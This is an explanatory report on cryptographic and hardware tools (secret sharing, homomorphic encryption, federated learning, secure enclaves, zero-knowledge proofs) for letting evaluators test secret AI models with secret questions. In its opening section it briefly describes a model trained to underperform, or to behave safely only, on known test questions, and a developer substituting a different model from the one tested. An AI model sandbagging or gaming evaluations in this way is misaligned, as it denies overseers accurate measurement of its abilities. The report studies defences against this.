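# Privacy-enhancing cryptography for AI governance researchers: the tools and the case for learning them

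## The two reports and the problem they address

Privacy-enhancing technologies let people use or check information while limiting what else they reveal. Most come from cryptography, the study of how to encode, protect and authenticate data, and a few depend on special hardware. Much of the early interest concerned personal data, such as medical records that researchers wanted to analyse but hospitals could not hand over. More recently, a small group of researchers has proposed using them for AI governance, where outsiders want to check facts about AI systems that companies keep secret.

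Suppose a company has trained an AI model and keeps its weights secret. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. An outside evaluator has written a few hundred questions to test whether the model will help someone plan a cyberattack. The evaluator keeps the questions secret too, because they lose their value once the company has seen them. But the questions and the weights must be on the same computer to run the test, and whoever controls that computer can normally read both.

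Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. Write $P_M$ for what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ for what the evaluator requires from the owner, with $P_E$ and $R_M$ for the reverse. The problem exists when $P_M \cap R_E$ and $P_E \cap R_M$ are both non-empty, meaning that each side requires something the other wants to keep private. They give two reasons for the owner to protect the model: training costs tens of millions of dollars, and thieves could do harm with the weights. The evaluator has reason to keep its questions private because they may contain dangerous material, and because a model that has trained on them will score well without having the ability they are meant to measure.

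There is evidence for the second worry. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong signs of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. Such leaks can be accidental, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer who knew the questions could deliberately train a model to underperform on exactly those tasks, or to behave safely only on them.

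The usual arrangement favours the developer. The evaluator sends the questions through an API, an online connection to the model, and the developer promises not to keep them. Some evaluators don't accept this promise. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested on the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test, but not on the part the test's makers hold back completely.

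*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a way to avoid the choice in August 2026. Google DeepMind and several partners had run a private Gemini model on private questions inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot look into. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used an old public model and a public dataset. Both trials used PySyft, open-source software built by OpenMined. Two earlier texts help to make sense of this case.

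### Garfinkel's tour

Garfinkel (2021) wrote *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* for complete non-experts. The report grew out of a 2016 workshop on blockchains at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Blockchains are shared records that many computers keep synchronized so that no single party can change them unnoticed. Most of the text dates from 2017.

This origin explains the choice of subjects. Garfinkel covers thirteen technologies. Four are blockchains and their applications (cryptocurrencies, smart contracts and smart property). Another five are trusted timestamping and logs that show any tampering, included partly because blockchains and their applications use them, and the older basics of public-key encryption, hash functions and digital signatures. The remaining four let people prove or compute something about data that stays hidden: zero-knowledge proofs, secure multiparty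 computation with secret sharing, homomorphic encryption and functional encryption. Garfinkel's 2017 draft, *Recent Developments in Cryptography and Potential Long-Term Consequences*, covered eleven. It left out functional encryption and secure multiparty computation for lack of space, although secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its input secret, bears directly on the case of the developer and the evaluator.

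In both versions, Garfinkel thinks it "premature" to predict that any of these technologies will transform the world as earlier ones did, but calls the area "well worth following". Garfinkel made this judgement in 2017 and still stood by it in the spring of 2021.

Garfinkel discusses AI in an appendix of seven points. Two concern surveillance, which AI could make more effective and perhaps also less intrusive. The next three cover forged photographs and videos, training on confidential data such as medical records, and the similarity between designing safe AI and designing safe smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically). The sixth point is about governance. If countries ever make agreements about AI, zero-knowledge proofs or computation on hidden data might let them verify compliance without sharing too much. The last point proposes training AI systems entirely on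 encrypted data, so that a thief could not use them. These points are a thin basis for a research programme, and Garfinkel doesn't present them as one.

### Hashes and signatures

The newer techniques rely on two older ones from Garfinkel's list. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. Anyone with the same file can compute the same hash, but changing one character in the file produces a completely different one. In practice, nobody can find two different files with the same hash or work back from a hash to a file that produces it.

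WikiLeaks has posted hashes of documents before releasing them, to show that it holds them. Readers can later check the released files against the hashes (in at least one case they did not match). The developer could likewise publish a hash of the weights on the day of the test. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the model, but if the company later showed an auditor a different file, the auditor would see that its hash did not match. The evaluator could also publish a hash of the questions, which would show that nobody rewrote the test after seeing the score.

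A refinement called a Merkle tree lets the evaluator reveal one question later while keeping the rest secret. The evaluator hashes each question, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. With a thousand questions, the evaluator could prove that the revealed question belonged to the original set by showing about ten hashes.

A digital signature shows who vouches for a piece of data. The signer has a private key and a matching public key, and combines the private key with the data to make a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the data. Web browsers check signatures to confirm that they have reached the real Amazon. An evaluator could sign a statement containing the model's hash and its score, and a reader could then confirm who signed it and that nobody had altered it.

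These tools don't solve the opening case. Checking a hash requires the file, and the evaluator is not allowed to have the weights. The evaluator has only a published hash and some answers from some model, with no way to tell whether the hashed weights produced those answers. Signatures are also limited, because a false statement can have a valid signature.

### Where structured transparency comes from

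*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the tools to AI governance. Garfinkel is one of its four authors. The paper has about seven pages of text and no mathematics, and it barely mentions blockchains. It adds secure enclaves and federated learning, which are not among Garfinkel's thirteen techniques. Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its several owners.

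The framework comes from an earlier paper, *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), which had mostly personal data in mind. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a prior decision about who should be able to know what, when, and what they should be able to do with it. The engineer and futurist Eric Drexler proposed the name. The aim is ancient. A secret ballot lets the public learn the count without learning how any individual voted, and a bomb-sniffing dog lets security staff check a suitcase for explosives without seeing what else is inside.

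This rests on a theory of privacy from Nissenbaum (2004), *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. Nissenbaum wanted to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which established theories handled badly. Nissenbaum argued that each social setting has its own norms about how information should travel, and that privacy suffers when a flow breaks the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor may properly share a diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. According to *the danger of contextual integrity*, a later critique, this may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

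The technical papers adopt the idea that what matters is where information flows, but they leave others to set the norms for those flows. Trask and colleagues openly acknowledged this in 2020, noting that a company could use the same tools to manipulate its customers without reading their data, so one has to ask whom a flow is ideal for.

### Four problems

The 2023 paper names four obstacles to controlling a flow of information. The first is the copy problem, which is that whoever receives information can pass it on or misuse it, with no technical barrier to stop them. An evaluator who gets the model's weights can copy them, and test questions given to the developer can end up in the next round of training. The 2020 paper said that nobody could ever truly solve this problem, and that tools and laws together could only limit the harm.

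A driver's licence illustrates the bundling problem. A doorman needs to know only whether the customer is old enough, but the card also shows details such as height and eye colour. Cutting out the date of birth and showing only that wouldn't work, because the doorman trusts the date only as part of the whole card. Similarly, the evaluator wants to know only how the model does on the test, but the obvious way to be sure of the result is to demand the whole model.

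Another problem, which the 2020 paper did not list, is the edit problem. The holder of information can change it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. Bucknall and colleagues explain that a developer may be tempted to show the evaluator one version and sell another, because the version customers like best may not be the one that looks best in a safety test.

A trusted third party could deal with all of this by taking the weights and the questions, running the test and reporting the score. But that party would then hold both secrets, and someone else would have to oversee it, which is known as the recursive oversight problem.

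### Five components

Bluemke and colleagues divide the remedy into five parts, again following the 2020 paper, and illustrate them with the example of a mailed letter. The last column shows how each part applies to the opening case.

| Component | Meaning | In a letter | Developer and evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without being able to read it | The envelope | The questions run on the model, yet the developer cannot read them and the evaluator cannot read the weights |
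| Output privacy | The recipient of a result cannot work out the hidden inputs | Leaving personal details out of the letter | The results do not let the evaluator reconstruct the model, or the developer guess the questions |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where information came from, or some attribute of it | The signature | The model under test is the one on sale, and the questions are the agreed ones |
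| Output verification | The recipient can check how someone processed the information | The wax seal | The score comes from running those questions on that model, with nobody tampering with the scoring |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake has a guarantee that the information will serve only its intended use | A safe whose combination only the recipient knows | Neither side can run a further test or send the results elsewhere without the other's consent |

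Input privacy and output privacy are easy to confuse, but a system can have the first without the second. For example, an evaluator might never see a model's weights but still see, for every word of every answer, the probabilities that the model assigned to the alternatives. Input privacy holds in this case, but Bucknall and colleagues note that these probabilities can reveal details of the model's architecture. The main tool for output privacy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results to strictly limit what a recipient can infer about any single data point.

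Privacy also makes verification harder, because a developer who hides the weights perfectly could be running any model. Not every use needs all five parts. For household energy meters, Trask and colleagues thought in 2020 that both kinds of privacy plus flow governance would probably be enough, because nobody there has a reason to fake the data. The developer and the evaluator have reasons to distrust each other, so their case is hard.

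### Structured access

A simpler remedy, structured access, is already in wide use. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the term for letting people use an AI system under certain conditions, without giving them what they would need to rebuild or modify it. OpenAI did this by offering GPT-3 to approved users through an API. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. Unlike structured transparency, which governs what people know about a system, structured access also governs what they can do with it.

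Shevlane argues that disclosing only part of a model's information rarely controls how the model is used. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the model fully, while the rest got no text at all. A developer who provides access through an API can control use more finely and can withdraw access.

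Bluemke and colleagues write that API access solves the copy and bundling problems. That is roughly right for the weights but wrong for the evaluator's questions, which an ordinary API delivers to the developer in readable form. Their discussion of outside scrutiny is about protecting the model and hardly covers the evaluator's secrets. The basic PySyft workflow in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), where a researcher proposes a question and the model's owner approves it, has the same focus. The 2023 framework can accommodate protection for the evaluator too, but later work had to supply it.

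### Five uses and a plea for open standards

The 2023 paper describes five uses. In the first, outside researchers test a leading model without receiving it. An early example was a plan to let civil society researchers examine recommender systems at Twitter and Microsoft through PySyft. In the second, a public registry helps users verify that the model answering them is the one that passed an audit. In the third, the owner of a therapy app checks, without reading anyone's conversations, that its model follows quality guidelines. In the fourth, several parties who pooled data or money decide together how others may use a model. The fifth is a regulatory market, an idea from Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, in which many groups submit tests and the maker of an education app can verify that a model is approved for use with children.

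These uses overlap. For example, an audit is of little use to the app maker if the auditor's software cannot pass on its result in a form the app maker can check. The main recommendation of Bluemke and colleagues is therefore to treat the problems as one system and build on open, shared protocols, as the internet's designers did. They feared that auditing start-ups would rush out incompatible products, or that one company would own the infrastructure, so they wanted the approach settled before practices became established.

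Some of this is under way. In March 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced that it would run evaluations with OpenMined's software and use the lessons for voluntary standards. One of the four authors, Andrew Trask, works with OpenMined and later led the 2026 paper on double-blind evaluation. OpenMined's PySyft is open source, which fits the recommendation, but the call for a common software base comes partly from people who build one.

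### What the texts ask of their readers

Neither text contains a syllabus or explains how much cryptography a policy researcher needs, as opposed to an engineer. Garfinkel only asks readers to follow the field. Bluemke and colleagues write that tools like those for data privacy "(and skill sets)" could be useful in AI governance, and that parenthesis is the closest they come to advice about training. Their firm recommendation is about how to design the system.

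A further claim is that governance researchers should learn these techniques. This depends on what the techniques can do today, what resources they require, and whether understanding them would change a policy researcher's work.

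## Secure computation, federated learning and enclaves

Four techniques can help two sides compute on data they do not want to show each other. Secure multiparty computation splits the secrets among several computers, and homomorphic encryption keeps data encrypted throughout the computation. Federated learning leaves the data where it is and moves the computation to it. A secure enclave computes on unencrypted data, only inside a protected part of a chip. The techniques differ in what they hide and whom the two sides must still trust, and their overhead varies by a factor of many thousands.

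### Adding up secret numbers

Suppose three AI labs want to know how many safety incidents they had in total last year, but none will reveal its own number. Lab A had 12, lab B had 30 and lab C had 7. They can use secret sharing, which splits a number into parts that look random. The labs do all their sums modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, so 212 becomes 12.

Each lab picks two shares at random and chooses a third so that the three add up to its count.

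| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's count | 45 | 80 | 87 | 12 |
| Lab B's count | 61 | 22 | 47 | 30 |
| Lab C's count | 93 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 99 | 7 | 43 | 49 |

Each lab keeps one share of its own count and sends one to each of the other labs. Lab A now holds 45, 61 and 93, which add up to 199, so it drops the hundreds digit and announces 99. Lab B announces 7 and lab C announces 43. Anyone can add these to get 149, then drop the hundreds digit to get 49, the true total.

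A single share reveals nothing. Even someone who saw two of lab A's shares, 45 and 80, would learn nothing about its count, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 99 and each would give a different count. No amount of computing power helps. (The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, so real systems use much bigger numbers than 100.)

Garfinkel dates the first economically significant use of multiparty computation to 2008, when over a thousand bidders took part in a Danish sugar beet auction without revealing their bids. Developers also designed a system to catch tax fraud in Estonia without exposing companies' records, but it never came into use.

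The main danger is that the parties holding the shares pool them. Some protocols protect the data as long as one party stays honest. Separately, a party could cheat during the computation. Lab B, for example, could make the total wrong by announcing 8 instead of 7.

### What the total gives away

Labs A and B can also learn lab C's number without breaking the protocol, by pooling their own counts and subtracting them from the total (49 − 12 − 30 = 7). Better cryptography wouldn't prevent this, because they could do the same if a trusted accountant collected the three numbers and announced only the sum. The protocol provides input privacy but not output privacy, because the total lets A and B work out C's number.

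The usual remedy is the random noise of differential privacy, which has an exact definition. Let $M$ be the procedure that produces the noisy result, and let $D$ and $D'$ be any two datasets that differ in one entry. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, adding or removing one entry can make a result at most about 11% more likely. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy and more noise. The $\varepsilon$ values of repeated releases add up, so the data's owners have to limit how many questions they answer to protect privacy.

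This works badly for three labs. To hide any single incident at $\varepsilon = 1$, the standard method adds noise that changes the total by only 1 on average. But lab C wants to hide its whole count. If a count could range from 0 to 30, the average error rises to 30, on a total of 49. With a thousand labs, the same noise would hardly matter. Differential privacy therefore suits large groups, such as those in the census and public health data that Bluemke and colleagues mention, better than a handful of competing companies.

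### Running a model on shares

Adding shared numbers is easy because each party just adds its own shares. Multiplying takes more work. Suppose the parties hold shares of $x$ and $y$. Before the computation starts, they also receive shares of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and of their product $c = ab$, none of which any party knows. They then reveal $x - a$ and $y - b$, which look random because $a$ and $b$ are. Since

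$$xy = c + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b),$$

each party can work out its share of $xy$ from what it already has. Every multiplication uses up a fresh set of random numbers and requires the parties to exchange messages. With further steps for comparing numbers, they can run any program this way, including a language model.

Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that these messages account for much of the running time. Normally a language model spends most of its time on large matrix multiplications. When it runs on secret shares, the smaller steps in between, such as turning scores into probabilities, take the most time because they require many rounds of messages.

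In 2021 Garfinkel wrote that multiparty computation made training a deep learning system about a thousand times slower. More recent work mostly concerns running trained models. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) splits the work between two servers. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with eight billion weights, on an input of 64 tokens (words or parts of words). The run took 10.6 seconds and used 160 gigabytes of random key material, which the servers can use only once. *FuseFSS* treats the weights as public by default, and hiding them too would add to the overhead.

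Larger models are still impractical to run privately. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems that run language models under multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption or a mixture of the two. The largest model anyone had run with full protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024, while leading ordinary models have passed a trillion. Das, Azad and Saxena project that a 70-billion-weight model would need 1,000 to 100,000 times the resources of ordinary computing. The fastest method would take about 115 seconds per token, after about 20 minutes of transferring 1.4 terabytes of keys.

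The format of a test therefore matters a great deal to an evaluator. On these projections, one pair of servers would take just under five days to run 300 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. With 200-token answers, the same number of questions would take about two and a half years.

The developer and evaluator could themselves be the two computing parties, which removes the worry about collusion, since neither wants to give the other its shares. But the fastest systems also need a third party to distribute random keys, and if it sided with one party, it could expose the other's secrets. In addition, 55 of the 62 systems assume that everyone follows the protocol and at most tries to learn from what they see, which may not hold for a company with a reason to cheat on its safety test.

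### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption needs much less back-and-forth. The evaluator encrypts the questions and sends them to the developer, who runs the model on them without decrypting anything. The answers are also encrypted, and only the evaluator has the key.

A toy version shows how this is possible and why it is slow. The secret key is 101. To encrypt a bit (a 0 or a 1), the evaluator adds to it a small random even number, called noise, and a random multiple of 101. One encryption of 1 is 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and another is 1 + 4 + 505 = 510. To decrypt, the evaluator divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. The remainder for 714 is 7, which is odd, so the bit is 1.

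The developer can multiply the two encrypted bits without knowing the key: 714 × 510 = 364,140. The evaluator divides this by 101, gets a remainder of 35 and correctly reads it as 1. But the remainders, 7 and 5, have also been multiplied to give 35. Multiplying by 510 again would make the remainder 175, but this is more than 101, so it comes out as 74. Because 74 is even, the evaluator wrongly reads 0.

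Practical schemes use far larger numbers and different mathematics, but they share the toy's two weaknesses. Encrypted data is much bigger than the original, and only a limited number of successive multiplications are possible before the result becomes unreadable. In 2009 Craig Gentry got around this limit by having the computer run the decryption procedure in encrypted form, which produces a fresh encryption of the same data with less noise. This is called bootstrapping, and it allows computations of any length but is slow.

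Language models bring further difficulties. The usual scheme for them, CKKS, can only add, multiply and move numbers around, so programmers have to replace operations such as division and square roots with long polynomials. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, adapted an earlier design to Llama-3-8B and found that converting the unencrypted weights into a form that could multiply encrypted data took almost two thirds of the time for matrix multiplication. By reusing the converted weights and making other changes, they cut the time for a 128-token prompt from 1,652 seconds to 366 on one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip.

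That was in September 2026. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and prompt length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover reading the prompt, not writing a long answer.

Garfinkel roughly estimated in 2021 that computing on encrypted data was a billion times less efficient than ordinary computing. Das and colleagues cite a recent estimate of about ten thousand times for language models. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the improvement is clearly enormous. Special chips may help further. Intel showed one in March 2026 that runs such computations around 5,000 times faster than its best ordinary processors, according to The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption, cryptography's holy grail, inching closer to mainstream use*. But the times above already come from graphics processors (GPUs),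 so they will not fall by nearly that much.

This arrangement is attractive to both the developer and the evaluator because the weights never leave the developer's machine and the developer cannot read the questions or the answers. However, Fan and colleagues aim to protect only the prompt and do not guarantee that the encrypted answers reveal nothing about the weights. They also assume that the server runs the agreed computation. A developer could secretly use a different model, and the encryption would not reveal it.

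Researchers have tried schemes that need less computation because they shuffle or divide up a model's internal numbers instead of encrypting them. Das and colleagues cite recent attacks that recovered the weights or the inputs from such schemes.

### Federated learning

Suppose three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 patient records want to train one model together without handing the records over. A coordinator sends each hospital the current model. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own records and sends back an update, which lists how much each weight changed. The coordinator averages the updates, giving more say to hospitals with more records, and repeats the process with the new model. If $w_t$ is the model in round $t$, $\Delta_k$ is hospital $k$'s update, $n_k$ is its number of records and $n$ is the total, then

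$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k.$$

If the hospitals want to change one particular weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1, the average is 0.04 + 0.06 − 0.06 = +0.04.

The records stay in the hospitals, but the updates can reveal them. A simple layer multiplies an input $x$ by weights and adds a constant. After training on a single record, the change to each weight equals the change to the constant times the matching part of $x$. If the constant changed by 0.2 and two weights changed by 0.6 and 1.0, the coordinator can divide to recover the record's values, 3 and 5. An update based on many records mixes them together, which makes recovering them harder but not always impossible.

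Secure aggregation deals with this by showing the coordinator only the sum. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. In hundredths, the weighted updates above are 4, 6 and −6. Suppose the random numbers are 17 for the first and second hospitals, 52 for the first and third, and 31 for the second and third. The hospitals then send

- 4 + 17 + 52 = 73,
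- 6 − 17 + 31 = 20,
- −6 − 52 − 31 = −89.

The coordinator adds these and gets the right answer, 4, because the random numbers cancel. If a hospital drops out halfway, they no longer cancel, so practical versions use secret sharing, which lets the other hospitals recover the missing numbers. Secure aggregation has the same weakness as the incident count, because two hospitals that know the sum can subtract their own updates to find the third hospital's. The finished model may also have memorised some records. Adding noise for differential privacy reduces both risks but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

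Federated learning sends the model to the data. Bluemke and colleagues reverse this for auditing, so that the model stays with its developer, the test is sent to the model, and only the results come back. They imagine a network in which many groups send tests to run on developers' own computers, much as a coordinator sends a model to many hospitals. PySyft, the software used in both trials of double-blind evaluation, began as a tool for federated learning.

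Federated learning protects only what stays in place. Each hospital can read the model it receives, and in the reversed arrangement the developer can read the test it receives. To protect the test as well, the two sides have to combine federated learning with another technique.

Federated learning has comparatively little overhead because it uses only ordinary computation. The main overhead is sending updates. For a model with eight billion weights, at two bytes per weight, each participant sends 16 gigabytes in every round.

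### Secure enclaves

Inside an enclave, the chip works on readable data at nearly full speed. It encrypts whatever the enclave stores in memory, using a key that never leaves the chip, so even an administrator with full control of the machine sees only scrambled data. Large models also need GPUs, so recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode in which the GPU and the main processor encrypt the data that passes between them.

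An evaluator still needs to know what is running on a machine in someone else's building. Attestation provides this in six steps:

1. At the factory, the chip maker puts a private signing key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads.
3. The evaluator sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as new.
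4. The chip signs a statement containing the hash, the random number and a public key that the enclave has just created.
5. The evaluator checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of the program both sides agreed on.
6. If everything matches, the evaluator encrypts the questions with the enclave's public key, and only the enclave can decrypt them.

The developer goes through the same steps before sending the weights. The program then runs the test and releases only what both sides agreed to release.

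Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is any good. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the software with that hash. Attestation also doesn't show that the inputs are the right ones. An enclave will correctly test whatever weights the developer loads, even if they are the wrong weights. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* about programs that fetch a weather report. Trusted hardware can guarantee which website the report came from, but not that the report is accurate.

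*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that running in an enclave cut an H100's tokens per second by 17.7% with one model and 21.1% with another. On NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of only 1–3% after careful tuning, but 30–40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so an independent measurement would be welcome. They found that the GPU's own calculations run as fast as they do outside an enclave, and that the delays come from handing work to the GPU and encrypting traffic between GPUs. Even the largest of these slowdowns is tiny compared with a factor of ten thousand, which makes enclaves currently the only practical way to run a secret test on a secret model of the largest size.

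Enclaves require trust in the chip maker, or in two of them if one company makes the processor and another the GPU. A maker that kept a copy of the signing keys, or whose government demanded one, could sign a false statement that would pass every check. A design flaw could also give the operator access to the enclave. Researchers have shown physical attacks on such hardware, which are a particular concern when the company being tested owns the machine.

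| Technique | What it hides | Whom or what users must trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multiparty computation | Each party's input, but not what the result gives away | Enough parties not to pool their shares, and often a dealer of random keys | 10.6 seconds and 160 GB of keys for 64 tokens on an 8-billion-weight model (Ma and colleagues) |
| Homomorphic encryption | The sender's data and the answers, from the computer that processes them | The encryption, and the server to run the agreed computation | 94.5 seconds for 128 tokens on an 8-billion-weight model (You and colleagues) |
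| Federated learning | The raw data, though updates can leak it without secure aggregation | The coordinator and the other participants, to a degree that depends on the safeguards | Ordinary computing, plus sending updates |
| Secure enclave | Data and code, from the machine's operator | The chip maker, and whoever checked the program | 1–3% of speed when tuned, up to 40% when not (Asad and Grunseid) |

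## Zero-knowledge proofs about AI models

Enclaves are fast, but everyone who relies on one has to trust the chip maker. Zero-knowledge proofs rely on cryptography instead, and convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to show that a particular model gave a particular answer without revealing the weights, which would address the edit problem.

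### Statements, witnesses and checking rules

Garfinkel explains the idea with a drawing of dots joined by lines. The statement is that some route along the lines visits every dot exactly once. The witness is the information that proves the statement, here the route. The checking rule is to follow the route and tick off the dots. $V(x, w) = 1$ means that witness $w$ passes the check for statement $x$. In an ordinary proof, the prover gives the checker $w$, while in a zero-knowledge proof, the prover convinces the checker that it has such a $w$ without revealing it.

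For an AI model, $x$ could be a question, an answer and a commitment to the model's weights. A commitment is a short value that fixes a secret, so that any later change to the secret can be detected. The hash of a file can serve as a commitment if the owner mixes in random data, which stops others from testing guesses about the contents. The witness is the weights, and $V$ checks that they match the commitment and that running the model with them on the question gives the answer.

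The method has to have three properties, which Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, define for a developer who proves something to an auditor:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the auditor accepts.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, a cheating developer has only a negligible chance of making the auditor accept.
- **Zero knowledge:** the auditor learns nothing about the witness except that the statement is true.

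### Two cups of balls

Garfinkel also gives an example without any mathematics. Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of balls, without revealing the number. Suppose each holds 7. Out of Bob's sight, she puts 25 balls in a bucket. She announces that the bucket will hold 32 after she pours in either cup. Bob picks a cup, she pours it in, and they count 32 balls. Bob doesn't know that the bucket started with 25, so he can't work out that the cup held 7.

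Suppose Alice is lying and the cups hold 7 and 8. The total will be 32 or 33, depending on Bob's choice, and she has to announce one number before he chooses, so she escapes detection half the time. If they repeat the procedure ten times, with a new secret number in the bucket each time, she escapes detection in every round with probability $(1/2)^{10} = 1/1024$. After thirty rounds, the probability is about one in a billion.

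Bob learns nothing because he could have written the record of the game himself. Each line contains an announced total, a choice of cup and a count that matches the total. If Alice draws her bucket numbers from a wide enough range, Bob could make up lines that look the same without ever meeting her. Cryptographers define zero knowledge formally by asking whether someone in Bob's position could make up the record this way.

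The same fact means the record would not convince anyone else, since Alice and Bob could have agreed on his choices beforehand. Non-interactive proofs solve this by replacing Bob with a hash function. The prover hashes everything it has fixed so far, and the hash determines the next challenge. Anyone can check the proof later. However, a cheating prover can now retry in private until it gets challenges it can answer, and at odds of 1/1024 a computer would succeed almost at once. Practical systems therefore aim for odds of around one in $2^{100}$.

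The best-known family of short non-interactive proofs, zk-SNARKs, dates from 2010. Garfinkel warns that these need an initial setup, which produces leftover data that anyone holding it could use to forge proofs. Rival governments would have to agree on who runs the setup and how to show that the leftover data has been deleted. Some newer designs avoid this setup, but their proofs are longer.

### Proving what a neural network computed

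*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how developers prove that a language model's computation was done correctly. The developer first commits to the weights, then rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers, usually modulo a large prime. It then runs the model, records every intermediate value and proves that they all satisfy the equations.

Each entry in the model's matrix products is a long sum, and a method called sumcheck lets the auditor check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the model multiplies the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 by the inputs 2, 5, 3 and 6, and the developer reports that the products add up to 45. The two sides label the four positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). They then use formulas that give the right values at those positions:

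$$w(s,t) = 1 + 2s + t, \qquad a(s,t) = 2 + s + 3t.$$

These formulas also have values elsewhere, for example at (5,3), and the auditor uses such points for surprise checks:

1. The developer adds up the products over $t$ only, leaving $s$ open, and sends $g_1(s) = 12 + 17s + 4s^2$. The auditor confirms that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 12 + 33 = 45$.
2. The auditor picks a random value, $s = 5$, and computes $g_1(5) = 197$. The developer sends $g_2(t) = 77 + 40t + 3t^2$, and the auditor confirms that $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = 77 + 120 = 197$.
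3. The auditor picks $t = 3$ and computes $g_2(3) = 224$. Only one product is left to check: $w(5,3) \times a(5,3) = 14 \times 16 = 224$.

A developer who reported 46 would have to send a false $g_1$ to pass the first check. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the false one is almost certainly wrong at a random $s$ from a huge range. The developer then has to send a false $g_2$ as well. The last step exposes it, because the developer has to prove that the committed weights give 14 at that point. In the zero-knowledge version, random masks hide these numbers.

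Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds. This is why checking is cheap.

Sumcheck suits additions and multiplications, but language models also use functions such as exponentials. For these, the two sides agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs. The developer then proves that every pair in its computation appears in the table.

Proving is slow partly because AI chips are good at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while some proof systems need numbers about 256 bits long. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, and together these take up far more space than the model. Xia and colleagues report that a prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total for one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-weight model. It fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because it processed one layer at a time.

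### Proofs about a single answer

The easiest claim to prove at scale is that a committed model gave a certain output. In 2024, zkLLM took about 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) notes that zkLLM dealt with only parts of the process. The DeepProve system proves whole answers, but for much smaller models. It proved 174 tokens per minute with GPT-2 (124 million weights) and 86 with a 270-million-weight version of Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute.

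Progress since then has been fast. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but only once per model.

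At that speed, proving a 1,024-token request takes about 9 seconds. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds, so with FlashProve the checker no longer saves time. But the checker needs only an ordinary processor and never needs the weights.

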